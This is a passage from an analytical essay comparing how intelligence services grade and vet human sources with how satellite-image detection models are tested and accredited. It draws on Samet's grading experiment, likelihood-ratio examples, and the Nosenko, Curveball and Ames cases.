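*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) reports the fullest early experiment on what the grades mean to readers. The subjects were 37 US Army captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence, 21 of whom had already used the grades at work. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they imagined that the enemy was about to attack either camp X or camp Y. For example, one report, graded A3, named X, and another, graded C1, named Y. The captains picked the more likely target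 in a hundred such pairs. On average, they chose the camp whose report had the better number, rather than the better letter, 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

The captains also estimated the chance that a report with each grade was true. Their estimates for B3, the grade suggested earlier for the clerk, averaged 67 percent. A letter one step worse lowered the estimate by about 7 points, and a number one step worse lowered it by about 15. The captains largely agreed on which grades were better but disagreed about what each one meant. Their estimates for "fairly reliable" on its own ran from 40 to 80 percent, as did those for "possibly true".

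Army doctrine told officers to grade the source with a letter and the information with a number, and to judge the two independently. Ten of the 37 captains answered as if the two grades were unrelated. The other 27 expected a good letter to come with a good number. At the end, 24 of the 37 said they could not really make the two judgments separately.

Samet recommended replacing both grades with a single figure for the probability that the report is true. The service would still keep a running record of each source's accuracy, perhaps divided by subject, for the people who manage collection. The experiment was small and had no correct answers to compare the captains' estimates with. The captains also saw only grades, without real reports, so the results may exaggerate how much they would rely on the grades at work.

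Later studies support the same conclusion. In one that Icard describes, 55 officers on an intelligence course rated 40 messages. The credibility of the content accounted for 57 percent of their judgments of quality, the message's relevance for 19 percent and its directness for 6 percent. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts about the accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness of graded information. These qualities can differ a good deal. For example, a report that a depot has a fence may be accurate but useless.

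Icard summarises two experiments reported in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). Readers treated A, B and C as favourable, D and E as unfavourable, and F as in between. This matters for new sources, because readers took the absence of a judgment as a sign of a middling source.

This causes trouble for a new detector. One version of the grading rules, reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), always bases the letter on a source's previous reporting and requires an F if there is none. A detector that had passed thousands of tests but never worked on a live problem would get an F, and readers would think it mediocre. A grading guide on the blog Tastes Of History instead grades technical collection on the accuracy or limitations of the particular system. Under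 that rule, the same detector might start with a B. Which rule to use is a practical question, because *Risk, Trust, and Bias* (2020) has already applied the NATO grades to a computer system that uses biometric data to support decisions.

An officer who gives a claim a 2 for credibility judges it consistent with other information on the subject. If an analyst has already taken that information into account and then raises the estimate because of the 2, the analyst counts it twice. Irwin and Mandel concluded that current evaluation methods hide subjective judgment more than they guide it, and they favoured flexible guidelines suited to the context over all-purpose grades.

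### The likelihood ratio

*From Unreliable Sources* suggests separating two quantities that the grades conflate: how plausible the claim was before the report arrived, and how strongly this source's report supports it. The NATO system lists something like each of them but has no rule for combining them. Bayes' theorem, from probability theory, is such a rule, and it has long appealed to intelligence officers. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article the CIA has since declassified, Zlotnick noted that phrases such as "very likely" and "better than even chance" already make intelligence conclusions statements of probability.

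The first step is to keep an event apart from a report of it. In the textbook *Intelligence Analysis Connecting the Dots*, E stands for the event and E* for a source's report that it happened. The strength of the report is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E* if E is true) ÷ P(E* if E is false)

A ratio of 1 means the report should not change the analyst's estimate, because the source was just as likely to make it whether it was true or false. To use the ratio, the analyst turns the earlier probability into odds and multiplies them by the ratio. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or one chance in favour for every nine against.

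Suppose a service has checked 30 of an agent's reports and found 27 right and 3 wrong, and that each claim was as likely to be true as false before the agent made it. The odds that a claim was true were 1 to 1 before the agent reported it and 27 to 3 afterwards, so each report multiplied the odds by 9. The agent now reports something that an analyst had thought 10 percent likely. Multiplying the analyst's odds of 1 to 9 by 9 makes them even, a chance of 50 percent.

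The agent's record of being right nine times out of ten comes from claims that were as likely to be true as false beforehand, but this claim was unlikely from the start. Many people would have overlooked that difference and expected 90 percent. Samet's captains may have made the same mistake. They were told only that a "usually reliable" source had reported an attack on their camp the next day, not how likely an attack was to begin with, and they put the chance of an attack at 73 percent on average.

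The answer also depends on how likely the earlier claims were before the agent reported them. If the agent mostly reported things that were already 80 percent likely, the odds beforehand were 4 to 1, and the reports raised them only to 9 to 1. The ratio is then 2.25, which raises the probability of the new claim from 10 percent to only 20 percent. A descriptor such as "a record of mostly accurate reporting" could fit either agent. It would be more useful if it also included whether any of the confirmed reports had surprised the service.

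Thirty reports is also a small sample. An agent who has been right 27 times out of 30 might have a long-run accuracy of between about 73 and 98 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. Over that range, the probability that the new claim is true could be between about 24 and 84 percent. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that such counts seldom mean much for human sources, because there are usually too few comparable past reports.

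Second-hand reports are weaker still. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, worked out how to weigh evidence that reaches a court through several steps of inference, and the same reasoning applies to the clerk. Suppose her friend would mention a launcher movement 90 percent of the time if it had happened and 10 percent of the time if it had not. If the analyst could hear the friend directly, the ratio would be 9. Now suppose the clerk is right 90 percent of the time about whether her friend mentioned a movement, and reports the opposite the rest of the time. The chance that she reports a movement is then 82 percent if the launchers moved and 18 percent if they did not. The ratio falls to about 4.6, and a claim that began at 10 percent rises to only 34 percent. But if the clerk's earlier reports were also second-hand, her record already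 includes this loss, and the analyst should not count it again.

### Testing where nothing is present

A developer can measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate that make up a detector's ratio. Suppose the imagery agency retests version 3.2 of the launcher detector on 500 images of sites with launchers and 2,000 of sites without. The model marks 460 of the images with launchers, a hit rate of 92 percent, and 60 of those without, a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. Dividing 92 by 3 gives a ratio of about 31. If the analyst had put the chance of a launcher at a site at 10 percent, a mark there raises that chance to about 77 percent.

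Counting sites gives the same answer. Of 1,000 sites like that one, 100 have launchers. The detector marks 92 of those 100 and 27 of the other 900. So 92 of its 119 marks, or 77 percent, are correct.

Suppose the sites in the field are harder than those in the test and the false-alarm rate there is 10 percent. The detector still finds 92 launchers, as before, but it also marks 90 of the 900 empty sites, so only 92 of its 182 marks, or about 51 percent, are right. A mark is then about as strong evidence as a report from the agent with 27 correct reports out of 30.

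| Source | Likelihood ratio | A claim at 10 percent rises to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right in 27 of 30 reports, on claims at even odds | 9 | 50 percent |
| The same record, on claims already 80 percent likely | 2.25 | 20 percent |
| Detector with 92 percent hits and 3 percent false alarms | 31 | 77 percent |
| The same detector with 10 percent false alarms | 9.2 | 51 percent |

The detection record that came with the mark at Varn listed a hit rate of 90 percent and 10 false marks, but it omitted the number of empty sites in the test, which is needed to calculate the false-alarm rate. With 100 empty sites, the false-alarm rate would be 10 percent and the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate would be 9. With 1,000, the false-alarm rate would be 1 percent and the ratio would be 90.

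An agent's record always has this gap. A service can check the reports the clerk made, but it has no list of the times launchers moved and she failed to mention it, or the times nothing moved and she rightly kept quiet. It can estimate her ratio only by assuming how likely her claims were beforehand. The analyst can't infer much from her silence either, because she may not have had lunch with her friend that week. A detector's silence can be informative. If the model in the retest had examined a clear image of a site and marked nothing, the chance of a launcher there would have dropped from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

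This advantage holds only if test conditions resemble those in the field. Ellison (2026) points out in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* that many intelligence questions concern things that are unprecedented or unique to one place and time, so suitable data may not exist. Launchers are less of a problem than the intentions of a new government, because armies have built many launchers and satellites have photographed them for decades. Even so, the agency cannot stage a test with a hostile army's newest launchers hidden in a wood.

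A similar warning applies to the model's score. Suppose the agency tested the model on images of which one in five showed a launcher, and 87 percent of the marks with scores near 0.87 were right. If an analyst then runs the model over a whole province, where perhaps one site in a hundred has a launcher, a mark with the same score has only about a 21 percent chance of being right. The chance falls, even though the model works as well as before, because there are far more empty sites for each launcher and the model marks some of them by mistake.

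Likelihood ratios also let an analyst combine different kinds of source. If the clerk's report has a ratio of 9 and the mark at Varn one of 9.2, together they multiply the odds by about 83 and raise a chance of 10 percent to about 90. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the two sources would not go wrong for the same reason. An army that sent dummy launchers to Varn under a genuine movement order could mislead both the clerk's friend and the satellite. And if an operator lowered the score required for a mark after reading the clerk's report, the ratio measured in the tests no longer applies, and the mark is partly a result of the report it seems to confirm.

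### Reducing the tests to one rating

Few ministers will want to work through likelihood ratios. Hughes and colleagues, who ran the exercise with senior British officials, proposed condensing the information in stages. Analysts would receive the full set of measurements, such as error rates at different score thresholds, along with details of where the model and its training data came from. They would reduce these to two qualities, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose the standard British terms for how probable a judgment is and how confident they are in it.

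The case for brevity is strong. Officials have little time, and one interviewee in the study thought that a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. During the exercise, officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others were left out of parts of it. One participant knew too little about AI to feel confident making any decision.

But accuracy is a poor choice for one of the two qualities if it means the share of images that a model gets right. Suppose two detectors are tested on equal numbers of sites with and without launchers. The first marks 92 percent of the sites with launchers and 3 percent of those without. The second marks 99 percent and 10 percent. Both classify 94.5 percent of the images correctly, so they would get the same score for accuracy. Yet if the chance of a launcher was 10 percent beforehand, a mark from the first detector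 raises it to 77 percent, while a mark from the second raises it to only 52 percent. The second is better for ruling sites out, because it misses 1 percent of launchers and the first misses 8 percent. A minister deciding whether to strike and a general deciding which roads are safe would both want to know which detector was used.

A single rating for historic consistency also loses information. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models got worse over time in 91 percent of cases, as new data drifted from the training data, so a record of steady performance is useful. But a detector can perform steadily at open depots for years and still fail in woods, and it can make the same mistake consistently. A single rating doesn't show either problem, because it describes the model in general and the analyst needs to know how it performs at Varn.

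Under the proposal, analysts would keep the details and remain responsible for weighing them, and officials could ask for a technical annex. The loss of detail would therefore mostly affect readers who never ask for one. If analysts can receive only one figure, the likelihood ratio at sites like the one in question would preserve more information than a general rating, because they can combine it with other evidence before choosing the wording for a minister.

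### A descriptor for the launcher detector

Ellison argues that analysts need to understand what an AI tool's outputs represent and what limits them, but don't need to know how to build the tool. Developers already write model cards, which are close to source descriptors and record a model's training data, intended use and limitations. A model card describes the model in general, but a source descriptor also has to fit the particular report, so the invented descriptor below covers both the detector and its mark at Varn.

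| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Launcher detector, version 3.2 |
| Intended use | Finding road-mobile missile launchers in daylight satellite images |
| Access | One image, 3 March, 10:42; half-metre resolution; no cloud; trees hide part of the marked area |
| Meaning of the label | A vehicle that trained image analysts would identify as a launcher from above; tests included no decoys |
| Training images | Mostly open depots and roads, so depot surroundings may raise the score |
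| Test | 500 images with launchers and 2,000 without; none used in training |
| Hits | 460 of 500 (92 percent) |
| False alarms | 60 of 2,000 (3 percent) |
| Likelihood ratio of a mark | About 31 across all test sites |
| Results at wooded sites | Found launchers in 12 of 20 images; false alarms in 4 of 40; ratio about 6, from very few images |
| Score | 0.87; the model draws a box at 0.80 or above, and nobody changed this setting for Varn |
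| Meaning of the score | In the test, 87 percent of marks with similar scores were right; one test image in five showed a launcher |
| Record in use | 35 marks checked: 26 right, 6 wrong, 3 unresolved; no checks of sites the model left unmarked |
| Changes since the test | None to the model; the army has begun using a new camouflage net |
| Reason for this mark | Unknown; the developer could not identify what in the image produced it |
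| Truthfulness | Not applicable |
| Contact | The imagery agency's model-testing team |

The row on wooded sites matters most here. At a ratio of 6, the mark raises a 10 percent chance to about 40 percent, well short of the 77 percent that the overall results would suggest. The 40 percent is a rough figure because it rests on so few wooded images, and the new camouflage net makes it even less certain.

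Directive 206 would put the descriptor in the main text of an assessment, where there is no room for 17 rows. A short version might read: "This is a machine detection from one clear satellite image. In tests, the model found most launchers and raised few false alarms, but it did worse at wooded sites like this one, and the tests included few such sites. Nobody can explain what in the image produced the detection."

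## Vetting an agent and accrediting a model

An analyst who reads that the clerk has a three-year record of mostly accurate reporting, or that the launcher detector found 92 percent of launchers, is relying on checks that other people made. Intelligence services check whether an agent is who they claim to be, has the access they claim, and is not inventing reports or working for the other side. They call this asset validation, or vetting. The nearest equivalent for a model is accreditation, a formal finding that the model has passed set tests for a stated use. Defenders of parity assume that a detector can pass tests as thorough as an agent's, but if services often vet agents badly, meeting that standard is weak grounds for trusting a detector.

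### How a service checks an agent

*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), explains that analysts and operations officers share the work of vetting. Analysts can judge whether a source's reports agree with each other, make technical sense and fit the access the source claims. Only operations officers can confirm that the source has that access, test the source's reliability and motives, and make sure that the other side does not control the source.

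The service first has to find out who the person is. Suppose the clerk began by walking into an embassy and offering to help. According to Mulligan, many of the most valuable agents started as "walk-ins". But most walk-ins are disturbed, making things up, or "dangles", people the other side sends hoping the service will recruit them. An officer would compare the clerk's papers and life story with what the service already knows about the brigade. Mulligan warns that this is getting harder, because a fabricator can now get a convincing life story from a language model and produce false photographs and documents that used to require an intelligence agency's help.

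The service next checks the clerk's access. Someone in a transport office should know who signs movement orders, what the forms look like and when the office closes, and the service can compare her answers with what other sources have said. It can also follow her to work, but surveillance in a hostile country is expensive and dangerous, so Mulligan suggests using AI-controlled drones to confirm where agents work and whom they meet. Drone footage of the clerk entering the brigade's headquarters still cannot confirm what she heard there over lunch.

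The handler can also ask questions to which the service already knows the answers. If an intercepted call revealed that a fuel convoy left on the ninth, the handler asks about convoys that month without mentioning the date. A wrong answer is a warning, but a right answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because an army that controlled the clerk would let her tell the truth about anything it thought the service could check. The handler also has few chances to ask. If they meet six times a year and the handler asks two such questions each time, the service has 36 answers after three years, whereas the imagery agency retested the launcher detector on 2,500 images.

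American agencies also use the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council worked out what would happen if an agency gave a fairly accurate polygraph test to 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, nearly 1,600 loyal employees would also fail. The share of liars is probably higher among agents than among employees, so a failed test would be stronger evidence of lying, but two liars in ten would still pass. Mulligan cites a newer AI system that used people's faces, eyes and head movements to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to be less accurate in the field.

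Comparing an agent's reports with other information is the part of vetting that analysts know best. Fresh tyre tracks at the Varn depot on 3 March would support the clerk's report only slightly, since fuel trucks leave tracks too. A fabricator who reads the newspapers can also fill reports with details that other sources confirm.

A handler's career may depend on a source, so an officer from outside the case should also conduct a counterintelligence review, checking the file for signs of hostile control. One sign is an agent who never reports anything that would do the army much harm. Another is an agent who keeps taking risks that should have led to arrest.

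The service has to repeat these checks from time to time, because people change jobs, run short of money or get caught. Reviews are easy to put off when a source seems to be doing well. In November 2019 the US Justice Department's Inspector General published an audit of how the FBI validates its informants. The rules required a more thorough review of anyone who had been an informant for more than five years, and the auditors found a backlog of these reviews. Validation staff told the auditors that the FBI had discouraged them from recording their conclusions and recommendations. If staff leave these out, the next handler can see from the file that a review took place but not what the reviewer thought of the informant. The FBI agreed with the audit's 16 recommendations. The audit covered only the FBI, and the CIA's record with foreign agents may be better or worse.

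### Five ways to judge one defector

An intelligence service can spend years vetting one person and still not settle whether that person is genuine. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, first offered information to the CIA in Geneva in 1962. He defected in February 1964, less than three months after Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy. Nosenko said he had seen the KGB's file on Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never used him. Some CIA officers thought Moscow had sent Nosenko to say this. The agency locked him up for more than three years, then decided he was genuine and hired him as a consultant.

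Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, reexamined the case in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987). Investigators had disagreed partly because they used different methods, which Heuer grouped into five approaches.

| Method | What the investigator does | Where it pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Looks for a reason to send a false defector | Plant: Moscow wanted to deny any part in Kennedy's death |
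| Anomalies and inconsistencies | Looks for gaps and contradictions | Plant: Nosenko had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow |
| Litmus test | Compares the defector with a source already accepted as genuine | Plant, for those who trusted Anatoliy Golitsyn, an earlier defector who had warned that false ones would follow him |
| Cost accounting | Works out what the defector's information cost the KGB | Genuine: Nosenko gave leads to Soviet spies and to microphones in the US embassy in Moscow |
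| Predictive test | Works out what should happen later if the defector is a plant, then waits | Genuine: the wider plot that his accusers expected never came to light |

All five methods can mislead. An investigator with some imagination can nearly always find a motive for deception, and an honest defector who drinks and boasts will contradict himself. The litmus test fails if the investigator picks the wrong source as the standard, and the KGB might have accepted heavy losses for an important enough deception. Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine and that investigators should not depend on one method. Tennent Bagley, who had handled Nosenko for the CIA, continued to argue in retirement that Nosenko was a plant.

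The polygraph didn't help. Examiners tested Nosenko in 1964, 1966 and 1968, and the CIA concluded from the first two tests that he was lying and from the third that he was telling the truth. In the late 1970s an expert working for a congressional committee judged the 1966 test the most reliable of the three.

People who test a launcher detector can avoid this kind of dispute when they know what was at each site. If the model marks an empty depot, they can count that as an error without guessing why the model marked it. The CIA had no comparable set of known facts against which to check Nosenko.

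### Curveball

The American services hardly tried to vet the source code-named Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected human intelligence for the Pentagon. The Germans would not let the Americans interview him and claimed that he refused to speak to Americans. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports from him. He described mobile plants for making biological weapons and claimed that one had begun production as early as 1997.

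Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether this was true. One of its officials told the Commission that it was only a "conduit", that validation was the analysts' job, and that a source was validated if the analysts believed the information. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, compared the reports with earlier intelligence and found them detailed and plausible. But nobody had confirmed that Curveball had held the job he described or been where he said he had been.

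Warnings about Curveball came early. He claimed to have been present at an accident with biological weapons that killed several co-workers. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him to check for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive, but Curveball appeared to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

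Satellite images also contradicted him. He had described trailers driving in and out of a site at Djerf al-Naddaf, and in 2001 two foreign services noted that images showed a wall across the route. The analysts set this aside because it did not fit the rest of his account. They speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites, but an analyst who reasons this way can keep believing a source whatever the images show.

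Curveball also had little support from other sources. Three other people had each supplied one report on mobile facilities. Defense HUMINT had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, and another took back his story in 2003. Yet the American agencies' joint assessment of October 2002, called a National Intelligence Estimate, attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources and stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The agencies called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his claims were technically plausible, but an outside reader would have thought they meant he was reliable.

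Around the time the estimate came out, a CIA division chief asked a German representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By the chief's account, the German called Curveball crazy, worried that he was a fabricator, and added that the German service would deny these doubts in public. The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other good sources on the subject.

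On 19 December, CIA officers met to decide how far to trust Curveball. A group chief from the operations side argued that no one had vetted him properly, that his stories had improved considerably over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had the equivalent of a green card. The group chief added that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to a place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A WINPAC analyst answered that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst appears to have won the argument.

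The group chief said that Pavitt, who ran the Directorate of Operations, told her around this time that judgments about Curveball were for analysts to make. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but told the Commission that he would have agreed with that. The Pentagon's collectors and Pavitt thus both left the decision to analysts, who could not check who Curveball was or where he had worked.

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations Security Council. The division chief said he had warned both the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin. McLaughlin did not remember this, and Tenet denied that Curveball had come up. The Commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed the doubts on to Powell.

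Ordinary checks exposed Curveball after the invasion. His former supervisors told investigators that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said their office had started the secret programme. Travel records confirmed that he was out of Iraq in 1998, when the accident he claimed to have seen supposedly killed 12 people. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the six-foot wall. The agency recalled his reports in May.

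American officers could hardly have interviewed his supervisors in Baghdad before the war, but they did have the images of the wall. The Commission thought that even without any warning signs, it was questionable to base such a broad conclusion almost entirely on one source the agencies had never been able to examine. The analysts were in much the position of someone reading an unexplained detection. They could study his reports but not how he came to make them, and they accepted the reports because they looked right and fitted what the analysts expected. Anyone who cites human sources as a precedent for trusting detectors should therefore cite vetted sources, and expect the detector to be vetted too.

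### Accrediting models for satellite images

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyses satellite images, has begun to accredit models of this kind. In August 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, announced a pilot programme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), he warned that the United States might have to apologise for a mistaken identification. The agency hoped the pilot would eventually lead to shared standards across the Defense Department.

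NGA (2024) described accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of how a programme develops and tests its models. So the assessors examine how a team built its detector and measured its errors. They do not vouch for any particular detection, just as officers who validate the clerk do not vouch for her news about the launchers.

By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that one was in use in NGA Maven, the agency's programme for detecting objects and finding targets, and that an intelligence community partner had developed the other. NGA had also set criteria for its own model card. Whitworth promised that accreditation would be quick and repeatable, unlike the onerous approvals government software often needs, but he gave no error rates or pass marks.

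In 2026 NGA invited companies to take part in its accreditation process. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch. The process takes 90 days, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which may help their makers win government contracts. The campaign's end date was 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). NGA's next director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May that the agency was also finalising a framework for its use of AI, as Breaking Defense reported in *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

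Britain has a similar proposal. Hughes and colleagues, who ran the exercise with senior officials, recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis. Models would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and developers would have to record known biases and what they had done about them.

### Taking the detector through the same steps

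It is easier to confirm that a model is unchanged than that an agent is. The imagery agency can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to confirm that the detector running today is the one it tested. No such check can show whether the clerk has changed sides since her last meeting.

A model's conditions of use are the counterpart of an agent's access. The accreditors should list the kinds of image their finding covers, such as snow-free daylight images of open depots at half-metre resolution. If they don't, the word "accredited" could mislead a minister, as "credible" did in the estimate on Iraq.

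A model's greatest advantage over an agent is that it can be tested against known answers, provided that the developer has not already used the test images. A developer can reuse images by accident, for example by training a detector on Monday's picture of a depot and testing it on Thursday's. The same launcher may be standing in the same place, and the detector will then look better than it is. It is safest for somebody else to keep the test images. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, announced an AI evaluation platform in July 2026 that will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

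The accreditors should also set the acceptable error rates before they see the results. Suppose they require a launcher detector to find at least 90 percent of launchers and mark no more than 4 percent of empty sites. Version 3.2 passes overall, with rates of 92 percent and 3 percent. But at the few wooded sites in the test, its rates were 60 percent and 10 percent. If the accreditors applied their limits to each kind of terrain, they would have to exclude woods from the accreditation. The mark among the trees at Varn would then fall outside the detector's approved use. An analyst could still request another image because of the mark, but could not cite the accreditation as a reason to believe it.

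Testers can't polygraph a detector, but they can change its images in ways that should not matter, such as adding haze, rotating the picture or lowering its resolution slightly, and check whether it still marks the launcher. A detector that loses a launcher when the picture is rotated by ten degrees is probably responding to something other than the vehicle. As in a counterintelligence review of an agent, reviewers can also ask who supplied the training images, who drew the boxes on them and whether anyone could have tampered with either.

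Once the detector is in use, the agency has to keep comparing its results with other information. Whitworth said that NGA receives millions of detections a day, so people can check only a sample. The sample should include images that the model left unmarked. Otherwise, a detector that misses more and more targets under a new kind of camouflage net will still appear to be working well.

### When the model changes

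O'Neil and colleagues advise organisations to test a retrained model as if it were a new source. A new version with a better overall score can still make mistakes that the old one did not. Suppose version 3.3 finds 470 of the 500 launchers in the test, ten more than version 3.2. It may have found 30 launchers that the old version missed and missed 20 that the old version found. If most of those 20 were under trees, an analyst who had learned when to trust the old version will now trust the new one in the wrong places. The model's record in use also has to start again, because version 3.2 made the 35 marks that people had checked.

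Error rates may also change without retraining, for example if an operator lowers the score at which the model draws a box, or if the agency starts buying images from a different satellite. The model's checksum will stay the same in both cases.

Repeating the whole accreditation each time would be slow. In the speech announcing the first two accreditations, Whitworth also described a system called GAMBLER, with which troops can train a new model in the field in hours or days, and a 90-day process can't keep up with that. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, a medical device manufacturer can describe in advance how it expects to change an AI model and how it will test each change. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An imagery agency could do the same, for example by letting troops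 add recent pictures of a known vehicle as long as the new model passes a fixed set of tests, including one for woods. A model for a new type of target would go through the full process.

Human sources also change, often without anyone noticing. If the clerk's friend moves to another office, or a security officer begins dictating what the clerk tells her handler, her next report may look just like the last one. The detector is easier to manage in this respect because its versions are numbered, as long as the agency actually retests it.

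### Many tests, shared faults

A detector is tested so many times that its record is better measured than any agent's can be. But its mistakes can spread much further. Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users across all the armed services and regional commands. If they all use the same detector and it mistakes stacked timber for launchers, it will make that mistake in every forest they search.

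Suppose instead that a service had a clerk at each of ten depots, each of whom gave a false report one time in ten. When all ten reported, one report would be false on average. The clerks would usually go wrong for unrelated reasons, such as a misheard name or a grudge. A detector with the same average error rate might be right about all ten depots if they were in open country and wrong about all ten if they were in a forest. Marks in three images of Varn, taken on different days, would not amount to three confirmations if the same shadows between the trees produced them all.

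An enemy army that discovers one agent can deceive an intelligence service through that agent, but it has to find the next one separately. If it discovers a pattern of netting that hides launchers from a detector, it can use that netting at every depot it owns.

Human reporting can fail in the same way when many reports depend on one person. Curveball supplied almost 100 reports, and analysts who counted reports rather than people would have thought the mobile plants very well documented. A shared fault in a model is also easier to repair than the faulty memories or grudges of ten clerks. Once a developer has found and corrected the confusion with timber, and the new version has passed its tests, the agency can install it for every user in a day.

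The agency could require a second detector to confirm the first, but the two would need to be different enough not to share the same faults. Companies often start from the same publicly available network and train it further on their own images, so their models may have the same weakness. The accreditors can check for this by running both detectors on the same test images and counting how often they are wrong together. If each falsely marks 3 percent of empty sites and the errors are unrelated, both should mark the same empty site less than once in a thousand sites. If they do so twenty times in a thousand, the second detector adds little to the first.

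## Why human sources mislead, and whether models have motives

A detector can mistake stacked timber for launchers in every forest it searches without anyone intending the error. The clerk, however, might report launchers at Varn because she needs money, or because a security officer has arrested her and dictated the report. Handlers therefore study why a source talks to them, as well as how often the source is right. The launcher detector has no motive to lie, and some people count this in the machine's favour. It is harder to claim that language models have no motives, and an agency might use them to write up detections.

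### What handlers learn from motive

A handler who knows a source's motive can predict which way the source's mistakes will lean and what might make a reliable source unreliable. Mulligan lists the standard motives as money, ideology, compromise and ego, which case officers remember as MICE. Compromise means the service has a hold over the source, such as evidence of a crime. The table below applies the four motives to an agent who reports on an army.

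| Motive | Likely slant in the reports | What could change the source's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Money | More reports than the source has news for, and more alarming ones | The service cuts the pay, or somebody else offers more |
| Ideology | Whatever discredits the government or prompts action against it | The source loses faith in the country the service works for |
| Compromise | The least that will satisfy the handler | The threat loses its force |
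| Ego | Exaggerated access, and guesses presented as knowledge | A new handler pays the source less attention |

Most people have more than one motive. The clerk's handler might expect her to report too often because the service pays her, and to make her superiors look careless because she is bitter about a missed promotion. Neither motive gives her much reason to name Varn over any other depot.

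Mulligan expects people who work on AI abroad to have a less familiar kind of ideology. Some fear that AI could destroy humanity, and they may agree to help the United States if they believe that only Americans will develop it carefully. A handler could reasonably trust such a person's sincerity and still suspect that the reports overstate the danger of a rival laboratory's work.

According to Mulligan, an agent may also start inventing information because they have lost access, fear that the service will end the arrangement, want more money, or have begun working for the other side. Any of these can happen to someone with an excellent record. Suppose the clerk's friend moved to another office in January, and the clerk has come to depend on the service's payments. She makes up new reports in the style of her earlier ones. Mulligan describes how an agent could do this by giving a language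 model old reports, colleagues' names and the handler's usual questions. The descriptor would still show three years of mostly accurate reporting by the clerk.

A source's track record is least useful when the other side controls the source, because an army can let someone report truthfully for years so that one false report will be believed. Suppose the clerk, if genuine, would report launchers at Varn 90 percent of the time when they were there and 10 percent when they were not, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the army controls her and wants the service to look at Varn, she will report launchers there in either case. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the army controls her, the chance of her report is 91 percent when the launchers are there (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) and 19 percent when they are not (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1). The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 4.8, so her report raises the probability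 of launchers at Varn from an initial 10 percent to 35 percent instead of 50.

A perfect record can be a bad sign. A genuine agent who is right nine times in ten has only about a 4 percent chance of getting 30 reports out of 30 right, but an army that checks every report before its agent delivers it could easily produce that record.

### The Ames-era reports

The CIA faced this problem after Aldrich Ames, an officer in its Directorate of Operations, began spying for Moscow in April 1985. Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* reports that Ames betrayed ten American agents in Soviet intelligence and other parts of the Soviet government that year, and that at least nine of them died as a result. Ames also revealed how the CIA validated its agents, so the Soviet services knew which checks a false source would have to pass. Until his arrest in February 1994,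 he helped Moscow feed selected information to the CIA through controlled sources, whose reporting the other side directs.

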